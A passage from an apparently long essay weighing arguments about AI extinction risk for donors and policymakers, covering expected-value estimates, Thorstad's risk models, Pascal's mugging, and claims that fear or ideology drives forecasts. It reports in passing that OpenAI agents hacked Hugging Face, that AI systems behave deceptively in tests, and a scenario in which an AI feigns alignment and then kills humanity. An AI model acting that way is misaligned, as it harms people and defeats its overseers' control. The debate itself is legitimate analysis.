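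Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, whose combined estimate was 1%. They thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, and harder to make safe. But they put the chance that serious failures would grow until humanity permanently lost power at only 5%, compared with his 40%. After reading their arguments, Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions.

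A donor also has to decide how to combine such different opinions. The ordinary average of the twelve reviewers' figures is about 17%, the median is just under 3%, and the geometric mean (the twelfth root of the figures' product) is about 1%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry to a Future Fund essay contest, argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. That may be right, but expected value depends on the ordinary average. A one-in-ten chance that the risk is 50% adds five percentage points to that average, however low the risk is in the other nine cases.

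The spread is wide enough to change a donor's choice. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI safety removes a thousandth of the risk. The money would then save lives more cheaply than the malaria charities on six of the reviewers' twelve estimates, but not on the other six. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters in practice for donors as well as governments.

### What a donor can do with a bad number

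Their essay, however, is about governments. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but they say that forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation that pays for safety research isn't limiting anyone's freedom, so this argument about legitimacy doesn't apply to it, though it would if the foundation paid for a campaign to ban AI models. The doubts about where the numbers come from apply in both cases, because they don't depend on who uses the estimates.

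Defenders reply that a donor who considers AI risk unknowable and so gives everything to malaria charities is still acting as if AI safety did less good per dollar. A commenter on the essay raised a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The commenter asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

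The critics place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a sensible rule for a ban, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two voluntary grants. The defenders' reply therefore shows that donors need some estimate, but not that any particular estimate is trustworthy, and a donor can reasonably prefer the option that researchers have tested in trials.

Another reply is that policy often has to rest on judgement. Governments prepare for nuclear war even though they cannot count how often it happens. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but adds that analysts have ways of handling uncertainty other than asking experts for a probability. One familiar alternative is to work out how effective a policy would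 have to be to justify its cost, then judge whether that is believable. The last column of the table does this for AI safety.

A second commenter on the essay raised a problem that may matter more to donors. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much deflection would help. They can't separate the two this way for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Any forecast of AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how much safety work will happen anyway. Even with a perfect forecast, donors wouldn't know how much difference another grant would make.

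### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over a long period, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. Here the word means that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today would settle whether it will happen.

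Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies would hand real power to an AI that badly misunderstood its instructions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important. Some AI systems already behave deceptively in tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and limit the damage with ordinary security measures.

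This argument works well for an AI that isn't smart enough to hide its failings. It is weaker for an AI like Bensinger's general, who behaves well until his army is strong enough. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also did harm outside the company, so developers don't always catch bad behaviour while the stakes are low.

The asteroid comparison also supports the AI safety donors it is meant to answer. Astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by taking more measurements. If research can reveal whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, that is a reason to fund it, as these donors already do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend more funding for research on AI risks, along with early warning systems and whistleblower protection. They think these measures would help however AI turns out, though that doesn't mean they would help more than bed nets.

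Their main dispute with many AI safety advocates is over laws that would keep powerful AI in few hands. They returned to it in 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes right but say a government needs stronger justification when it acts before any harm has occurred. Restrictions would gain little time, they argue, because rivals and freely available models are only months behind the leading ones. They would put that effort into resilience instead, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own security holes and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

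They now also pay more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he wasn't losing much sleep over it.

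In November he and Kapoor helped found a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that AI agents have improved quickly on research tasks with easily checked answers. In the first tests on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models. They still expect institutions to slow AI's effects and want resilience at the centre of policy, but they now treat the event that would invalidate their framework as worth watching for.

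### High risk, low reward

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate in the table, has another argument that works even if the highest estimates are right. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he asks how valuable it is to reduce existential risk if humanity faces the same risk in every century.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence and *r* the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth

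v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*. If it survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

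(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

If the project removes a tenth of this century's risk, it is worth 0.1*v*, or ten years of human existence, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the project prevents more danger, but the people it saves have a shorter future ahead of them, and the two effects cancel out.

For equal cuts in percentage points, pessimism about the risk weakens the case for funding. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*.

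Thorstad tries several changes that might help the pessimist. If centuries grow steadily more valuable, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. Even a project that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one century.

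These values are still large. Suppose a century of human existence amounts to about 10 billion lives, the risk is 10% per century, and $1 billion lowers it by 0.01 percentage points this century. That removes a thousandth of the risk, so it is worth a thousandth of a century's lives, or 10 million, at $100 each. The earlier calculation, with a quadrillion future lives, gave 100 billion. Constant risk makes the benefit 10,000 times smaller, but it is still larger than the 800,000 lives from counting only people alive today.

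AI safety could therefore still be a good buy under Thorstad's model, but counting the long-run future can't justify funding a project that barely lowers the risk. If the same $1 billion lowered the risk by only 0.0001 points, it would cost $10,000 per life saved, more than bed nets cost.

### A dangerous period that ends

Longtermists who think the risk is high can answer that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. Those that survive it may be safe for a very long time.

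If the risk falls to *l* after this century, the people a project saves can expect a future worth v/l instead of v/r, and the project is worth f × r × v/l. With a 20% risk this century, a 0.1% risk in each later century and a project that removes a tenth of the present risk, the project is worth 20 centuries. This is 200 times its value under constant risk, and, unlike in that case, a higher present risk makes the project more valuable.

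The estimated value falls quickly if the danger lasts longer, because humanity then has to survive every dangerous century before it gets the benefit. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth, to 18%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
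| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The figures for one century follow from the formula, and the others are Thorstad's. (The text of his draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a 0.1% risk, but his own formula and table give 16.)

The long-run case needs a short period of danger followed by an extremely safe one. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them all too weak. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety and less on consumption. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that the model also assumes societies will spend their money as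 well as possible. The third reason is that people might settle other planets, but colonies there would protect them from asteroids and probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most for AI, which is that a superintelligent AI with good goals might end the time of perils by managing every other danger. He mentions this in a footnote and says the question is too large for his paper. Someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive this century and then either destroy humanity or protect it can accept his mathematics and still reach an enormous estimate. But they must also believe that the protection would last for hundreds of centuries, and no past event provides evidence about that either.

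Thorstad criticises other parts of the argument in a companion paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk, where he accuses longtermists of three mistakes. First, they talk about lowering the total risk over humanity's whole future, which makes an enormous achievement sound tiny. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million in each century. Second, they ignore background risk, although people saved by AI safety work could die in a pandemic soon afterwards. Third, they assume that future populations will grow to fill the available space, although demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

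In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself so fast that it soon becomes far more intelligent than people. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. To keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace, the industry came to need about 18 times as many researchers as it had needed in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up a process, and large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance.

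These reasons for doubt come mostly from research done by humans, but AI systems could serve as the extra researchers. Narayanan said in his July keynote that AI was advancing very rapidly at AI research. The tests by Kapoor and his colleagues should be more informative than the history of computer chips.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also challenges mathematical results that other writers use to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. These challenges help explain why his estimate in the reviews was so low. But his argument about constant risk doesn't depend on that estimate, so a reader who trusts Soares's figure still has to answer the argument.

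### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

When a longtermist multiplies a small probability by a vast number of future lives, critics often call the argument Pascal's mugging, as Karnofsky did in 2012. The name comes from Pascal's wager, which holds that even a slight chance of an eternity in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile.

Suppose the stranger in the puzzle asks for $10 and promises you $100 trillion tomorrow. If you put the chance that the stranger will pay at one in a trillion, the expected return on your $10 is $100. If you lower the probability to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can raise the offer to $100 quadrillion. Because there is no limit to what the stranger can promise, handing over the $10 always has the higher expected value.

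Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mistake in AI safety. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every future life, then preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

Defenders answer that the chances they claim aren't tiny. Carlsmith gives more than 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher who was leaving Anthropic gave that estimate for the next ten years.

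This reply works against the charge of mugging, because nobody thinks it irrational to act on a 10% chance of death. But it can't be used to answer the earlier objection, because it relies on the figures that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

A donor also pays for only a small part of the solution. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Voters are in a similar position, since one vote almost never decides an election, but few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. It seems fairer to judge the whole effort. But even the full $1 billion would have only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, whereas a large bed-net programme is almost certain to save some lives. A donor who accepts the expected-value estimates may still care about that difference.

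Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than any certain benefit. This view is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or have a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble looks better. Now suppose you are repeatedly offered a trade that multiplies the number of lives by a thousand but reduces your chance of success by 0.1% of its current value. Each trade looks good, but after 20,000 of them your chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million.

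To stop accepting such trades, you have to refuse one at some point, even though you would give up almost nothing and could gain a thousand times as much. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain threshold, but then a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a risk counts at all. It is therefore reasonable to reject longtermist calculations because they look fanatical, but nobody has a tidy rule for doing so.

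### Cluelessness

Even a donor who knew the exact risk might not know whether a particular grant would raise or lower it. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Almost any action has effects that spread for centuries. Holding a door for a stranger may change when the stranger gets home, which children are born, and what those children go on to do.

Hilary Greaves argues that ignorance of an act's long-term effects is usually harmless. Holding a door open for someone seems as likely to lead to a future saint as to a future tyrant, so the unknown effects cancel out. The harder cases are those where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no way to weigh them against each other.

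Thorstad gives the example of technology that could push an asteroid away from the earth. It could also push one towards the earth, and Ord and others think developing it might make humanity less safe. Similarly, an AI safety grant that makes AI more reliable may also help a company sell it sooner. A campaign to slow AI down could backfire, which is part of MacAskill's dispute with MIRI. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions meant to prevent catastrophe could cause one, because they would concentrate control in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

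The probability estimates don't answer this objection, because a 10% chance of catastrophe makes it more important to act well but also makes mistakes more harmful. A better reply is to choose grants that are less likely to backfire. Paying for an early warning system, for example, has far fewer obvious ways to do harm than speeding up a leading AI company.

Cluelessness applies to bed nets too. Saving children changes how many people live in the future, how fast economies grow and how much people pollute, and nobody knows the total effect over a thousand years. Effective altruists who fund nets rarely worry about this, because they count only the lives saved in the next few years. A donor who treats AI the same way can't count the astronomical numbers of future lives.

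### Leaving out the far future

The mathematician Gowers (2026) argues in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points and counts only people alive now.

His sum avoids Thorstad's objection because it doesn't depend on how long humanity would have lasted afterwards. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and writes that his arguments do little to challenge them. The sum also means that Pascal's mugger can't promise to save more than about 8 billion people. If a $1 million grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it saves eight lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, and a donor can turn it down as too expensive without any theory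 of fanaticism.

Cluelessness is also less severe, because the donor only has to predict effects over a few decades. But a grant could still bring the catastrophe closer within that time.

The present-day argument doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because leaving out future generations makes the case for donating depend even more on how much the money lowers the risk. Gowers wrote his post after the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked him to join its advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be. The 0.1% is his supposition, and even Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more.

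## The claim that fear, faith or ideology produces the forecasts

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend mostly on judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what shapes that judgement. Some critics blame fear. Others see the forecasts as religious prophecy or a science-fiction plot in technical language, or trace them to a family of ideologies popular in Silicon Valley. Explaining why people believe in the danger doesn't show whether it is real, but it can affect how far to trust the people who warn of it.

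### How anxiety could produce a forecast

According to the anxiety account, worried people choose to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for AI risk, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are scattered around 5%. The 50 with the highest estimates then change careers to work on it. A survey of the field will give a figure well above 5%, although nobody has learned anything new. This would happen even if all 1,000 were calm, but anxiety would raise the figure further if anxious people start with higher estimates.

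People who work on AI risk repeat alarming scenarios to one another. Ten colleagues who fear the same thing can sound like ten separate pieces of evidence, even if they all got the idea from one essay. Vivid detail also makes a scenario more convincing. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes an ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and sends drones after the survivors. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

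They also read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. The AI in that story strikes only after "it looks like alignment was solved". If a dangerous AI would behave exactly as well as a safe one, good behaviour is no evidence either way, and a careful forecaster would not change their estimate of the risk. A frightened forecaster might raise it, and if they also raise it after bad behaviour, their estimate can only go up.

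Finally, Olvera suspects that many in the "loud minority" who call extinction likely speak with more certainty than they have, in order to make other people act. This fits badly with the rest of the account, in which fear is supposed to make people sincerely overestimate the danger, because someone who exaggerates on purpose privately holds a lower estimate. Both could happen at once if leaders exaggerate and their followers believe them, but then the followers overestimate the danger because they trust the leaders, and fear explains less.

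### Who blames fear

Critics usually defend only part of this account, and several of the best-known ones put more weight on bad reasoning than on fear.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as a hostile group, which he calls "othering", partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. He argues that because people know very little about future AIs, their fears "expand to fill the vacuum".

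Hanson bases his case on markets and law rather than psychology. He expects many companies to supply many AIs, and to test them carefully because the companies and their customers would bear most of the losses from failures. He also argues that people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, so AIs wouldn't need human morals to do the same. If he is right, the fear is exaggerated, and his psychology helps explain why people feel it anyway. But if companies can't tell what their AIs are doing, his psychology doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated. That ignorance wouldn't be a reason for calm either, since hope can shape people's guesses as easily as fear can.

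Pinker is harder to classify. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or promoted others who said, that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid, and that they are untrustworthy because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" but says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

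Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In November, Pinker came closer to the anxiety account when he described such odds as "moods with decimal points". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a commentary written in Rand's voice, quotes the remark. The phrase suits an estimate that nobody can derive, but a forecaster can pick a number by feel without being afraid.

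In 2023 Pinker had given a fuller diagnosis, accusing people who worry about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" that they share with parts of effective altruism. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they are far beyond experience. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the passage in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and wrote that his own view was "not far from" it. Neither man mentions fear there. The complaint applies to people who present a long chain of events as likely, but less well to Carlsmith, who put a probability on each of his six steps and multiplied them, which is the standard way to account for the uncertainty each step adds.

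Venkatesh Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly 20 years and has friends among them, also blames their way of thinking. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) uses "EA formation" for the whole network of philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism and AI safety, and describes its moral reasoning as abstract, short on evidence and "totalizing". Its members readily say that they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but they rarely doubt the framework that produced the number. Someone from another discipline or moral tradition might see something that the framework can't represent. If Rao is right, the forecasts deserve less confidence, but they could as easily be too low as too high.

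Valentine, a member of the community, takes the psychological explanation furthest. In the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine suspects that many very intelligent people carry distress from early childhood and attach it to whatever catastrophe is at hand. Valentine predicts that by 2028 people will say AGI is taking a little longer than they thought but is still just around the corner. If the situation then "feels basically like it does today", Valentine wants the community to reconsider its focus on doom.

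Valentine's test is useful because few critics commit to a date. But Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and a test that depends on how things feel is poorly suited to people who are misled by their feelings. AI has also advanced since then. Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

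### Prophecy and science fiction

*Consider chilling out in 2028* describes how Valentine's parents were unimpressed by talk of doom because they had heard it before. When they were young, people had warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists predictions of catastrophe by more distinguished people. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, largely because of chemical weapons. After the Second World War, H.G. Wells said that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear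 war.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident prophecies. It is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct extinction forecast. Any list of past forecasts will therefore contain only failures, whatever the real risk. Mueller's examples are also mostly about war. The forecast about European civilisation was wrong about gas, which armies hardly used in the Second World War, but that war still killed tens of millions. Other warnings may have failed partly because people acted on them.

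Reassuring beliefs about humanity's future have a poor record too. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) makes the religious comparison more directly. Many people who speculate about AI expect a "technological singularity", a point at which progress becomes so fast that human and machine intelligence merge. Some mock it as "the rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Grba sees fantasies of omnipotence and immortality in the idea, and suggests that in most stories about superintelligence, the word could be replaced with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning.

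The test is good at identifying vague claims. "A superintelligence will solve climate change" reads much the same if "deity" replaces "superintelligence". The test applies to less of the case that AI safety researchers now make. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over several days, and an account of how they did it wouldn't make sense with a miracle in place of the agents. However, the hack doesn't show that the larger claims about superintelligence are sound, and those are the claims that make extinction seem possible.

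*Varieties of doom*, an essay from within the rationalist world, lends the comparison some support. It describes LessWrong as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death", with time as the enemy. People who hope that AI will let them live for centuries have an unusually large stake in how it turns out. This could make them expect advanced AI too soon, but it is less clear why they would expect AI to kill them, unless their dread comes from the same hope.

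According to Grba, science fiction and computing have long borrowed from each other. The mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. Jack Good revived it two decades later as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine keeps improving itself. By the late 1980s others, including the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, had turned this into the singularity. Grba accepts that science-fiction stories can inspire useful thought experiments but warns that they are drama written to entertain, and so a poor guide to what a technology will do.

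Drama needs villains and disasters, so people who learned about AI from novels may find disaster too easy to imagine. But Grba also reports that the same novels gave several generations of engineers their ideas. If engineers try to build what they have read about, a technology's resemblance to science fiction is little reason to think that nobody will build it.

Grba also argues directly against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Most people who worry about AI would agree, since they fear an AI that seeks power as a means to some other goal. Critics who treat this fear as a myth may not look closely enough at what the people who hold it are saying.

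### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined a name, TESCREAL, for the ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an article in a student newspaper, explains that the letters follow the order in which the movements appeared and that the movements grew from shared traditions and assumptions. The name stands for:

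- **Transhumanism**, the belief in using technology to extend life and enhance human minds and bodies
- **Extropianism**, an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism that had an active mailing list in the 1990s
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation of a technological singularity, often with the hope of steering it
- **Cosmism**, the hope that humans or their descendants will spread through space and transform it
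- **Rationalism**, here meaning the community around LessWrong
- **Effective altruism**
- **Longtermism**

The thesis is partly historical, and it is largely right about how the movements overlap. Bostrom is a transhumanist whose papers shaped longtermism, and Yudkowsky helped to found both the rationalist community and the field of AI safety. The more serious charge concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 paper, discusses "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Grba also cites a 1996 email in which Bostrom told the Extropians' list that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 but, in Grba's view, conspicuously failed to withdraw that claim.

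Some critics conclude that all concern about controlling advanced AI is fundamentally rooted in eugenics, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a survey of the dispute. The main replies it reports are that the critics' label treats separate ideas as one, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever other views its early advocates held.

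Both replies are sound as far as the forecasts are concerned. A person can reject all seven ideologies and still think companies are building something they won't be able to control. The seven also don't lead to one forecast. Some people who share this intellectual background want to build superintelligence as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid it, so the ideologies don't explain why someone reached one conclusion rather than the other.

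The thesis has more force against the value that longtermists put on avoiding catastrophe. Grba points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any failure to reach "technological maturity" or to spread beyond the earth. Under that definition, a future in which humans live fairly and sustainably on earth forever, without much new technology, could count as an existential catastrophe. The huge numbers of future people in longtermist calculations also depend partly on hopes of space settlement or simulated minds. A donor who doesn't share those hopes can reasonably cut the numbers, which greatly weakens the longtermist case but doesn't change the calculation that counts only people alive now.

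Torres has since gone further, calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult". In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. The examples include Bankman-Fried's private jets and an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire that an effective altruist organisation bought. Such spending has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill people, though donors have good reason to care about it. It also fits poorly with the idea that fear drives the same people.

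### When the cause of a belief matters

Critics who dismiss a belief because of where it came from commit the genetic fallacy. A hypochondriac can have cancer, for example, and if a scan shows a tumour, the patient's temperament is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The cause of a belief does matter when the belief itself is the evidence. Suppose you put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and then a respected researcher tells you that she is alarmed. Perhaps she would be alarmed 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. In that case your estimate should rise to

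(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Now suppose you learn she is so anxious that she would be alarmed 90% of the time whether or not AI was dangerous. Her alarm is then not evidence of danger, so your estimate goes back to 5%. It doesn't fall to zero, because her anxiety isn't evidence that AI is safe.

Much of the support for a forecast such as a 10% or 30% chance of AI catastrophe is the forecaster's own judgement. A critic who could show that fear had distorted that judgement would seriously weaken the forecast, but not an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal has some use for power.

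Some of the opinions come from people with no obvious reason to be unusually frightened. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People don't usually get into those conferences by being afraid of AI, so the self-selection in the anxiety account can't easily explain the result. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, respondents may have picked up the alarm from the news, and their answers are still guesses. Even so, anyone who attributes the forecasts to anxiety has to explain why a large part of a profession with every reason to like its subject shares the concern.

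### Whether the fear or the belief came first

Anyone who comes to believe that AI may kill their children will probably be distressed, so finding a lot of distress in the field would not show that distress produced the belief. Torres, one of effective altruism's most hostile critics, likewise theorizes that a period's "existential mood" arises from what people assume about extinction, including how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

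Nobody seems to have measured how anxiety affects forecasts of AI catastrophe. The evidence so far is personal testimony, such as *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by an effective altruist. In 2022 the writer read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, was "freaked out" and found it intellectually convincing. But it "didn't feel that real", and the writer did little about it, later settling on a more moderate view. The writer felt strong fear only after the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

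For this writer, the argument came years before the lasting fear. But a defender of the anxiety account could also use the story, because the writer had doubted, deep down, that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years until one dramatic event, the hack, changed that. The hack was real evidence that AI agents can slip out of control, but the writer couldn't easily tell by introspection whether it was strong enough to justify such a large change or was just vivid.

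A better study would measure people's anxiety before they had heard much about AI risk, then record their forecasts over several years. If anxious people gave earlier dates and higher risks than calm people who had read the same material, fear would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check the forecasts that had come due to see which group had made larger errors, since the calm people might be the ones who were wrong.

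### Forecasts that fear would produce

Feelings other than fear could also distort a forecast. People who love technology may expect it too soon and overlook its dangers. Others find the idea of catastrophe so unpleasant or silly that they refuse to consider it. Financial interests can also lead people to play down the danger, and Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders are promoting the recent attacks on people who warn about AI.

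Sceptics' forecasts need scrutiny too. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. The 2022 exchange was about whether later models would get past simple failures, such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander says Pinker is "just being stubborn", which is also a diagnosis of character, but the failed predictions would count against Pinker's judgement whatever his character was like.

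These pressures would leave different patterns of error.

| Pressure | Error in dates | Error in harm | What moves the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Too early | Too severe | Frightening events and the mood of colleagues |
| Excitement | Too early | Too mild | Impressive demonstrations |
| Denial | Too late | Too mild | Very little, until the change is obvious |

Forecasts that turn out too early wouldn't be enough to show that fear produced them, because excitement produces the same error. The harms would also have to be smaller than predicted. If AI advanced faster than the worried forecasters expected, that would be evidence against the claim about fear, though it would not show that they were right to expect a catastrophe.

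It is harder to test whether mood affects the forecasts, because frightening events often carry information. The best test is to look at frightening events that tell experts almost nothing new, such as a bestselling book or an emotional resignation letter. If forecasts change as much after those events as after a surprising test result, mood is probably affecting them. Revised dates can fit either explanation. 80,000 Hours moved its expected date for AGI back to the early 2030s, as a calm forecaster would after disappointing evidence. But Valentine had predicted roughly the same response, in which the date moves a little later and the urgency remains.

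Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because no one would be alive to score them if they came true. The record can show only whether the same forecasters have been right about the speed of progress and about smaller harms.

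## The charge that money creates the alarm or serves the AI companies

Critics make two opposing accusations about money and AI risk. Trump administration officials and their allies say that rich effective altruists paid to turn a worry few people shared into policy that harms the AI industry. Writers on the left, and some people who want AI development stopped, say that the movement is too close to the AI companies to restrain them and may even be helping them.

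### Paid fellows in Washington

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, explains that a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for government staff in this way.

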